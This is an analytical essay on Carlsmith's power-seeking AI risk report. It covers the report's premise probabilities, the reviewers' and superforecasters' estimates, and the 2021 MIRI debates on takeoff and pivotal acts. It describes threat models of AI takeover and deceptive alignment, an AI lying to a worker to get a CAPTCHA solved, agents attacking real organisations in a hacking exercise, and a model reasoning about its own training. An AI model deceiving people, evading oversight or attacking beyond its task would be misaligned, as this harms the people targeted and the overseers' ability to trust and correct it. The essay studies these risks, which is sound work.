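A system can fail at practical alignment without being an APS system. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a hacking exercise in which agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

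GPT-6.2 Astra probably doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition, mainly because nobody has shown that it outperforms the best humans at a task that brings power. It may be close, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed in every attempt to break into a network that its successors broke into every time.

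## Carlsmith's six premises and the 5% estimate

Carlsmith breaks the argument for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises. He gives each premise a probability by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six probabilities. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right. He uses "APS systems" to mean the capable, planning, strategically aware systems he considers dangerous.

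| Premise | Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in misaligned ways when in use than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
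| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

### Why he chose these numbers

Carlsmith's 65% estimate for the timelines premise reflects his own view of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's other reports and on expert opinion. He doesn't argue for the figure, and he invites readers to substitute their own.

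Carlsmith puts 80% on the incentives premise mainly because planning and strategic awareness seem so useful for the work people want AI to do. He uses "incentive" broadly. For example, if people want tables and flammable ones are cheapest to make, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones. The other 20% covers worlds where collections of specialised systems do the work, or where neural networks do it without planning in the strong sense his argument needs.

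Carlsmith argued that alignment could be difficult because of how systems are trained. Developers usually reward behaviour they can measure. The measure may be only a proxy for what they want, and it can stop tracking what they want when a system optimizes hard for it. A system may also score well without having the objective its developers intended. Carlsmith therefore expected it to be very hard to build a system that would behave well on every possible input.

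But the premise covers only the inputs a system actually encounters, and Carlsmith was much less sure about those. He thought training hard against any visible grab for power might help a lot. A system could pass its tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if its objectives gave it a reason to seek deployment and nobody caught it, and developers would be looking for this. On the other hand, developers might overestimate their control over a very profitable system, or competition might push the less careful ones to release a system they knew was risky.

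A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a small fraction of what Covid-19 cost the United States, which one estimate put at $16 trillion. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance of damage on this scale if people are building systems that are both misaligned and tempting to use. He expected many developers to be involved, some of them careless, and the record on climate change made him pessimistic about international cooperation. The other 35% covered the chance that smaller accidents, or *warning shots*, would make people act in time, that the systems would be too limited to do so much harm, or that companies would avoid such expensive mistakes.

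A trillion dollars of damage would still be far from nearly everyone permanently losing power. After a serious accident, people might recall products, pass laws or sign treaties. Nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. Correction could still fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from the accidents, or if safe methods made systems more expensive or less capable. Researchers call this disadvantage an *alignment tax*, and it would cause careful developers to fall behind careless ones.

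Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought much about the final premise, to which he gave a 95% probability. You could reject it if you believed that very intelligent systems would all come to share the right values, so that losing power to them wouldn't be so bad. He doesn't believe this, because a program built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets more intelligent. He thinks people may one day be right to share power with AI, but wants them to make that choice deliberately.

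### How firm the 5% is

Carlsmith calls the 5% estimate highly unstable. When he used low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

Carlsmith also warns that the product of the six probabilities is a lower bound, because AI could take power even if one of the premises is false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release one that didn't look attractive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. The estimate leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

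Carlsmith also had reasons to doubt his own judgement. The scenario seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and predictions that specific usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't give new figures for the premises, but setting timelines to 100% raises the product only to 7.9%, and setting incentives to 100% as well raises it to 9.9%. So unless he had become almost certain of both, he must also have become more worried about one of the later premises or about catastrophes that don't fit the list. He had already told one reviewer that he was thinking of changing his figure for disempowerment, because the worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might largely be the ones where people lose control altogether.

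A reader in late 2026 might well make the same two changes, since the leading systems are at least close to the APS definition and companies are openly competing to build agents. That gives about 10%, but Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty probably needs updating too, because it took into account that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time to prepare, and more than 40 years will remain before 2070 for something to go wrong. Raising alignment difficulty to 60% would bring the total to 15%.

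### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to fill in a questionnaire about the report and give a probability for each premise. Carlsmith published 12 reviews, with some of his replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), adding the last of them in 2023. The reviewers included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace; the AI researcher Neel Nanda; the forecaster Eli Lifland; Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI.

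Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), before looking at Carlsmith's. He got an overall estimate of 3%, then decided that his probability for high-impact failures was too low and raised the estimate to about 4%.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
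| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Shah | – | – | – | – | – | – | 3–4% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
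| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The table leaves out an anonymous computer scientist who put the risk below 0.001% but seems to have read some of the premises differently. The median of the 12 reviews is about 3%, a little below Carlsmith's figure. Soares's estimate is nearly four million times Thorstad's.

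Modest disagreements about the premises can produce a large gap in the final risk estimate. Aschenbrenner gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. His numbers for the other premises were each lower by a factor of about two, which made his final estimate a tenth of Carlsmith's. Lifland agreed with Carlsmith about timelines and catastrophe but gave higher numbers for every premise in between, and his final estimate was six times Carlsmith's.

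Wallace's 2% estimate is low only because he thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070. If his timelines figure is set to 100%, his other numbers imply about 17%. The same change gives 8% for Carlsmith, about 2% for Aschenbrenner and just over 1% for Garfinkel. Readers who relied on these reviews in 2021 now have reason to check which premise kept each estimate low.

### Whether people could stop a dangerous system

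Much of the spread came from disagreement about how people would respond once a misaligned system caused trouble. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought they could usually stop it. He compared such a system to China, which he described as a badly misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. China's rivals still hold it in check. A rogue AI would face other AI systems, and governments could stop shipments of chips to it or fire missiles at its data centres. He also thought that societies were, if anything, much too cautious about new technology, noting that regulators had halted a Covid vaccine during the pandemic over extremely rare side effects.

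Carlsmith replied that competition between powerful agents doesn't necessarily help those who can't compete. People keep one another in check, and no single person rules the world, but chimpanzees are still powerless. He imagined many AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, none able to defeat the others. No human institution can keep up with any of them. Rival AI systems would protect people only if people could build equally capable aligned systems or had some other lasting advantage.

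Aschenbrenner also found it implausible that many different systems would all deceive people in the same way. Carlsmith answered that the systems wouldn't have to conspire, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

Aschenbrenner's 50% for catastrophe followed from his optimism about correction. He expected people to fight hard against an AI with terrible objectives, so those that did take over would mostly be only slightly misaligned. Such an AI might, for example, maximise economic output, properly understood, but neglect opera. He also suggested that AI might develop good values by itself, since even a process as crude as evolution produced human morality. Carlsmith thought that a system trained to maximise clicks wouldn't end up with anything like human morality.

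In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) took nearly the opposite view. He doubted that people would get a trillion-dollar warning shot, because an AI able to do that much damage would probably be nearly able to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning they did get. Covid-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, he wrote, and governments still hadn't stopped gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new and sometimes more dangerous abilities.

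Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but noted that the public had reacted strongly to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to cause that reaction, but he didn't expect an AI to be capable of killing 50 million people without also being capable of killing more.

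Soares also explained that people could fail at alignment even if it weren't extraordinarily difficult, as long as it took longer than the gap between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody releasing one. Carlsmith expected no such sudden deadline. He pictured years of work with weaker APS systems, each released gradually, with developers learning something from each about the next. Companies have since released a long series of steadily more capable systems, which fits Carlsmith's picture better, though Soares was mainly worried about systems more powerful than any of these.

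Garfinkel's estimate was low for a different reason. In his answers to the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he found the argument that planners will tend to seek power the least convincing part of the report. He was nervous about relying so much on the idea that an AI has "objectives". In a system with many parts, such as a fully automated company, trouble might come from how the parts interact, and keeping people involved at certain points could then prevent it. Carlsmith's discussion of why people might use systems they knew to be misaligned changed his mind the most.

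Garfinkel also found it hard to say what would count as disempowerment. Robin Hanson had described a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains, and Garfinkel thought one could argue either way about whether that would be a loss of human power. Carlsmith said it depended on whether the emulations counted as human and on how deliberately people had handed over control. The reviewers may therefore have been estimating the probabilities of somewhat different events.

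### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics thought Carlsmith's method of calculation had made his estimate too low. Yudkowsky had described the problem in a Facebook post in 2016. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a probability of 50% and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's numbers.

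Yudkowsky called this the *multiple-stage fallacy* and traced it to three mistakes. People don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so dividing almost anything into enough stages can make it look unlikely.

An invented example shows how much the failure to update can matter. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each of three bad events has a 10% chance if they are competent and a 90% chance if they are not. Each event then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three 50% chances gives 12.5%. The true probability that all three happen is 36.5%, because once the first has happened, governments are probably incompetent and the other events become much more likely. The right numbers to multiply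 are 50% for the first event, 82% for the second given the first, and 89% for the third given the first two.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from this fallacy. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about 50%, which multiplies out to 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought an argument should be divided where people can reasonably be unsure about one part and not another. His own argument, he thought, needed at least three parts: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is a real problem, and people fail to solve that problem. If something like a very fast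 takeoff links the premises, he preferred to make it a separate premise.

He had also tried to guard against the fallacy by including a three-premise version of the argument in the report's appendix. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming possible and affordable, 35% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones, and 20% to such systems then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%. If the number of premises had been lowering his estimate, halving that number should have raised it. But this is a weak test, because he deliberately kept the versions consistent and had grown used to thinking in six premises.

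The appendix also rewrites the argument in terms of survival, which gives a 95% chance that people avoid this kind of catastrophe. Soares pointed out that this doesn't help, because survival still requires only one premise to fail. He wanted Carlsmith to consider what survival might require, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If someone gave these 50%, 75% and 60%, numbers Soares offered purely as an illustration, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might well survive without all three. This is a good reply, since Soares's version overlooks other routes, as Yudkowsky accused sceptics of doing.

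Lifland (2022) made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, using an analogy to board games. Good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be confident of winning. For AI, a win would be a stable state in which no developer releases a system that takes over. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular system will cause a disaster. If many developers can build such systems, and all of them have to avoid disaster indefinitely, a probability above 90% for some of the premises may be reasonable even though it sounds overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that the stable state was important, but thought that forecasting a good future would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing aligned AI.

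The reviewers' numbers give some idea of how large the bias is. Kokotajlo's estimates for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Soares got 69% from six premises and 77% from three. Dividing the argument into steps therefore seems to lower people's estimates, but by a factor of less than two in both cases, which is far too little to explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Even on Carlsmith's six premises, Soares's answer is 13 times as high, so the two mostly disagree about AI and about how people will respond to it.

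### The case that 5% is too high

Thorstad's review puts the risk at about one in five million. The estimate is this low mainly because Thorstad assigns 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% raises it to 0.7%.

Thorstad wanted a positive argument that AI systems would seek power. His *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Power would help almost anyone, including toddlers and toads, his examples from 2023. They could get more of what they want by taking power from humanity, but it doesn't follow that they are disposed to try. For an agent that reasons well, trying makes sense only if the likely gain outweighs the downsides and the chance of failure.

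The toad is a poor comparison because it can't make plans about power, and Carlsmith restricted his argument to systems that can. But an AI with bad objectives might see that power would be useful and still not seek it because the attempt would probably fail. This supports a lower probability of high-impact failures as long as people can detect and punish such attempts, but the support weakens once an AI could expect to succeed. Gaps in an argument also seem insufficient to justify a figure as low as 0.1%, which requires good evidence that alignment will be manageable.

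Other sceptics had different doubts. The anonymous software engineer thought alignment would probably be hard but gave high-impact failures only a 10% chance, expecting people to learn from warning shots. Wallace suspected that building APS systems would require understanding a good deal about AI goals, which would help with aligning them. Tarsney thought that in some cases where AI took power, perhaps people should have given it that power anyway.

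### The superforecasters' answers

The reviewers knew the subject well, but Open Philanthropy had chosen them and several already worked on AI risk. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes an attempt to get a more detached opinion. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the exchange collapsed. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report.

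They first answered the questionnaire alone, with an added question about the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters also joined in on the platform. After a final round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
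|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build systems that were dangerous and hard to align. Their figures give a 42% chance that his premises about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty all hold, twice his 21%. But they were much more optimistic about what would happen next. Their figures imply a 0.5% chance of catastrophe if those three premises hold, compared with his 25%.

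The superforecasters' answers aren't fully consistent. Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain the gap, but so could the use of medians, because a group's median for a whole question needn't equal the product of its medians for the parts. They also gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance, half their figure for APS systems. The definitions differ, so both figures could be right, but Carlsmith wasn't sure the differences justified so large a gap. They separately estimated a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, conditional on AGI arriving by 2070.

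Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little, because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. He was especially reluctant to defer to their 40% estimate that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, since that is largely an ethical question.

The 5% for disempowerment is the most important number in the table. It implies a 95% chance of regaining control, which seems high because the disaster in Carlsmith's premise would involve systems clever enough to resist correction. Humanity has recovered from trillion-dollar disasters before, and Covid-19 didn't come close to ending human control of the world, but a virus can't plan as these systems could.

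### Evidence about alignment and power-seeking

In 2021 Carlsmith had to judge alignment difficulty and high-impact failures almost entirely by argument. There wasn't much more evidence two years later, when Hadshar reviewed it.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes some evidence of deception from early 2023. An AI that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to do it. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the AI replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. This showed that a system could lie to a person to help it complete a task. It doesn't show much about alignment difficulty, because Carlsmith worried about systems that deceive their own developers during testing so that the developers will release them.

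In 2026, Apollo Research found behaviour in GLM-5.3 that comes closer to that worry. The model sometimes considered how its actions in training would shape its later behaviour. Carlsmith had hoped that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, but there is less reason for that hope if a model does this. In 2021 he called deception a "fairly specific behavior" that required a particular pattern of incentives, and at least one real model now shows part of that pattern.

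The same finding also supports his optimism about testing, because Apollo's researchers caught the behaviour by reading the model's reasoning in routine tests. Such behaviour may be harder to catch in a model that doesn't write its reasoning down. Overall, the finding seems a reason to raise the estimate for alignment difficulty somewhat above 40%, but nowhere near Soares's 90%.

The most relevant case for high-impact failures is the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise in which agents targeted real people and organisations. Its relevance to alignment depends on why the agents did this. If an agent mistook a real company for part of the exercise, Carlsmith would call that an ordinary error. If it recognised the company as real and attacked it anyway because that helped with the task, the behaviour would be misaligned in his sense, and he would count any access it gained as a form of power.

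Either way, the incident caused many orders of magnitude less than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith expected people to see early, contained failures like this one long before a disaster, and his 65% estimate for high-impact failures depends largely on how they respond. If developers correct the fault after one bad exercise, that is a reason to lower the estimate, but repeated incidents while companies give agents more access to real systems would suggest it is too low.

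## The 2021 debates between MIRI and researchers close to Open Philanthropy

Carlsmith expected people to learn from weaker AI systems before they had to deal with a really dangerous one, but Soares doubted they would. In September 2021, the month Soares wrote his review, he and Yudkowsky began arguing about similar questions with researchers from other groups in a chatroom, and they continued until late November. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the logs and published them between November 2021 and early 2022 as *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

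Cotra and Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy took part, as did Shulman, who advised it. Christiano, who had helped shape Cotra's report, had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI, and Shah at DeepMind. They all took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic than most of the others. According to MIRI, he thought researchers had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising ideas for changing that. MIRI left the logs largely unedited to give outsiders a "relatively unfiltered snapshot" of the disagreement. The series also includes the exchange about biological anchors.

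### Whether an AI that does decisive work must be dangerous

Yudkowsky thought that once people knew how to build AGI, someone careless would eventually destroy the world with it unless a more careful group first used AGI to prevent this. He called such an intervention a *pivotal act*. He and Ngo debated whether an AI capable of a pivotal act could be safe.

Shah summarised their debate, both men corrected his summary, and Shah and Yudkowsky then continued the argument. Yudkowsky started by arguing that a plan to change the world will soon go wrong unless the planner forecasts what will happen, notices obstacles and finds ways around them. He called this kind of planning *consequentialism*, a search through possible futures for one that scores highly. He saw the deep learning systems of 2021 as long lists of shallow rules of thumb, and he doubted that such a list could produce plans like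 these.

He thought developers would eventually select a system that plans like this, because they keep selecting systems that do more impressive things. But selecting for results doesn't determine the system's goals. Staying in operation and gaining power help with most goals, so he expected a catastrophe by default.

Soares compared such a plan to a laser that must hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors. The laser needs some way to refocus when fog scatters the beam and to correct its course when a mirror deflects it. People who try to switch an AI off or change its goal interfere with its plan as the fog and mirrors interfere with the beam. Safety researchers want a system that overcomes every obstacle except this human interference, which Soares thought was very unnatural to ask for.

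Ngo saw several ways to get the benefits with less danger. An AI might do excellent research on alignment without making long-term plans about the real world. It might describe a plan and leave people to decide whether to carry it out. Developers might also restrict what it reasons about, or train it to make plans with certain properties, such as deference to a person, instead of plans that bring about a particular outcome.

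Ngo didn't like Shah's use of the term "narrow AI" for all of these systems. He pointed out that humans are generally intelligent too, and he didn't think every AGI would be capable of destroying the world. He thought many systems could be general enough to be very useful but not capable enough to be deadly.

Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from the work itself, because a system that can do research that saves the world is already powerful enough to end it. He compared asking for a weak system that can do this to asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that leaving people to carry out the AI's plan doesn't help much if they can't understand it, and that if the plan is too weak to have large effects, the AI makes little difference. He accepted that Ngo's other designs were possible, but thought they would make a system worse at reasoning, so the first AGI probably wouldn't use them.

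Shah took a middle position. He agreed that powerful planning was frightening, but thought Ngo's proposals would raise the level of intelligence at which it became deadly. For example, if people have to carry out an AI's plan, the plan can kill them only if it is too complicated for them to notice where it leads. He thought there was a real chance this would keep people safe until AI was capable of a pivotal act.

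Yudkowsky suspected that this sort of optimism depended on vague language, so he asked what an AI that "helps with alignment" would do. It might hand over a textbook from the future on how to build a safe superintelligence, which would be powerful enough to matter but dangerous. It might help researchers review the literature, which would be safe but far too weak. Or it might help them translate the numbers inside a neural network into concepts people understand, which was the kind of help Shah meant. Yudkowsky expected this to give people better evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, but no way to stop it. Shah answered that they could use the evidence in further training to change the system.

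Shah also thought Yudkowsky was vague about how people would build a superintelligence and why it would end up with bad goals. Yudkowsky could describe in much more detail how it might kill everyone. When Shah pressed him, Yudkowsky suggested a system like MuZero but much larger, trained on video games, text, images, puzzles and robots. This is more concrete, but it still doesn't explain why the training would produce goals bad enough to cause extinction.

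### Whether the economy would give a warning

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40% in successive years would count as the four-year doubling, since it multiplies output by 2.06. Even a "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards, because doubling output in four years takes steady growth of 19% a year, and the world economy was growing by 3% or 4%.

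The test concerns the order of events, not their dates, so someone can expect a slow takeoff that starts soon. A four-year doubling would also be a warning.

At Ngo's request, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, and on 14 September he and Christiano debated it directly. Christiano mainly argued that slightly worse versions of a technology come first. He reasoned that if an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, there should have been one years earlier that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would already have transformed the world.

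He applied the same reasoning to AI research. At some point AI would double the speed of the whole field, even with the remaining bottlenecks. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. AI would overtake human researchers when it was making progress about as fast as they were, so its impact would then be doubling about once a year. He saw no reason for AI to go from making negligible progress to doubling its impact every ten seconds.

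Christiano also argued that sudden jumps tend to happen where few people have been working, because nobody has yet found the easy improvements. He expected AI to attract enormous investment well before it became overwhelming, with hundreds of billions of dollars at Google alone going to automate AI research. Competition would then make it very hard for a small team to get far ahead. However, he thought an abrupt takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

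Yudkowsky doubted that the warning would show up in economic output, because he thought laws and bureaucracy held back growth more than a lack of cleverness did. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and the rest of the delay came from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. Similarly, AI that could build houses would not produce many more of them where building them is illegal. He expected output to stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

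He also rejected the idea that a system with 95% of the technology should have a large fraction of the effect. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as people but far less than a tenth of the impact on the world. No company with most of Jeff Bezos's ideas was worth a tenth as much as Amazon, and no cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin.

A nuclear chain reaction shows how a smooth change can have an abrupt effect. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a thousand neutrons will almost certainly have died out after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, there will be about 22 million. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold. Deception might too, because an AI that expects to hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait, while one that is sure it can hide everything has reason to act.

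Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might develop differently. He argued that the human case still proves that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability, whether or not anyone is looking for it.

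Steady improvement in AI could still have abrupt effects, so both arguments can be partly right, and economic output is a poor way to settle the disagreement. Christiano said he had mainly learned from the conversation that Yudkowsky didn't expect a model from nowhere to earn a lot of money, even if such a model could end the world.

### Whether past trends are any guide

The argument about takeoff became an argument about how to forecast. AI Impacts had studied the history of technologies such as ships and bridges to see how often progress suddenly jumped, and found that it rarely did. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the study, Cotra explained that nobody thought AI was much like a bridge. The study was about how often someone finds an innovation far better than what came before when many people are already trying to improve a technology.

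Shulman thought the results showed that breakthroughs are usually small enough to average out when thousands or millions of people contribute. He expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI was improving its own software and hardware, but he thought Yudkowsky was adding a "separate, additional miracle" by assuming someone would discover an unprecedentedly good algorithm at just that time.

Yudkowsky saw no connection between bridges and AI. He imagined forecasters at the dawn of humanity measuring how high various species could fly, to estimate whether one would ever leave the atmosphere. Bensinger similarly argued that whether an algorithm can reason like a scientist on modest hardware is a fact about computer science, and that it would be odd if the lengths of bridges revealed much about it. This is a good objection to using the history of technology alone, but Shulman also had evidence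 from AI, which had been passing human ability in one field after another for decades.

They disagreed even about what to conclude from the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Yudkowsky thought the first flight simply happened one day, after earlier machines had failed to fly, and he doubted that anyone could have predicted it from trends in travel. Cotra replied that it had little effect on travel until people had spent decades improving aircraft. Christiano thought AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight with systems such as AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and was now in the long period of improvement that follows.

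They had a better test in the board game Go, where DeepMind's programs had beaten the best humans years before many people expected. In an earlier session, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how large the jump was. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By DeepMind's figures, its best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five.

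Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go result was about five years ahead of the trend, but after working through the figures he settled on about ten. He attributed the jump to DeepMind assigning a large team to Go, which few people had worked on before. Yudkowsky worried that people could search the past for whichever measure made events look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before DeepMind's success. Still, a trend that can be off by ten years after only five is useful only if you can tell beforehand when someone is about to invest heavily.

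Christiano asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of the kind of jump Yudkowsky had in mind. He considered the atomic bomb the most extreme plausible case, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars. It also came from the United States, which by his estimate accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky said he feared AI more than nuclear weapons because he expected it to be different from earlier technologies.

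### Why they could hardly find a bet

Yudkowsky often cited AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as evidence for his view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky couldn't count such surprises in his favor unless he had said something beforehand that implied they were more likely. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made an error, because AI had moved even further from gradual progress between 2015 and 2020 than he had expected. Christiano offered to bet about almost anything measurable in AI.

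To make a bet, Yudkowsky and Christiano needed a prediction they disagreed on, but both thought their views fitted the present world. If a benchmark showed a steady trend, both would bet on it continuing. Cotra suggested taking a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise above trend in the next two or three years. Yudkowsky expected to argue over what the trend was. For example, if AI had been taking less and less time to get from human to superhuman level, he would claim that trend as his own, and Christiano would want to bet on it too.

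Yudkowsky and Christiano also misjudged each other's views. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely that ordinary programmers would earn $10 million a year, or that someone would spend $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano didn't expect either before the world had faced the danger from AI.

In the comments on his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. If Yudkowsky's boldest prediction was right, he could not win a bet on this until 2045 or just before the world ended.

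Christiano and Yudkowsky also failed to agree on a bet about Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. A forecaster that uncertain will usually lose to one who predicts a definite trend, but will occasionally win by a lot, so it takes many bets to find out who is better.

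Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same trouble with EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of experience. Yudkowsky at first thought that the result, if real, refuted Christiano's view. By one estimate, the best comparable version of MuZero would have needed four times as much experience. Christiano guessed that performance on this problem had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, so another fourfold gain wasn't shocking. Few people had been working on the problem, and it had little economic value. He said that a clever idea from an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view if it led to a big commercial application. This standard is reasonable, but it excludes most of the surprises that Yudkowsky could point to in advance.

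### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a question they disagreed on, which was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems over two days. Yudkowsky put the probability at at least 16%, which he got by doubling a public forecast of 8%. Christiano, who had competed at the IMO, first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, but he revised this view after looking at old problems and the scores needed for medals.

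Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms in February 2022.

- The AI had to earn a gold medal at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest, under time limits like those for human contestants.
- Its developers had to build it before that year's contest.
- A silver or bronze medal didn't count.
- Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%.
- Christiano separately put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth.

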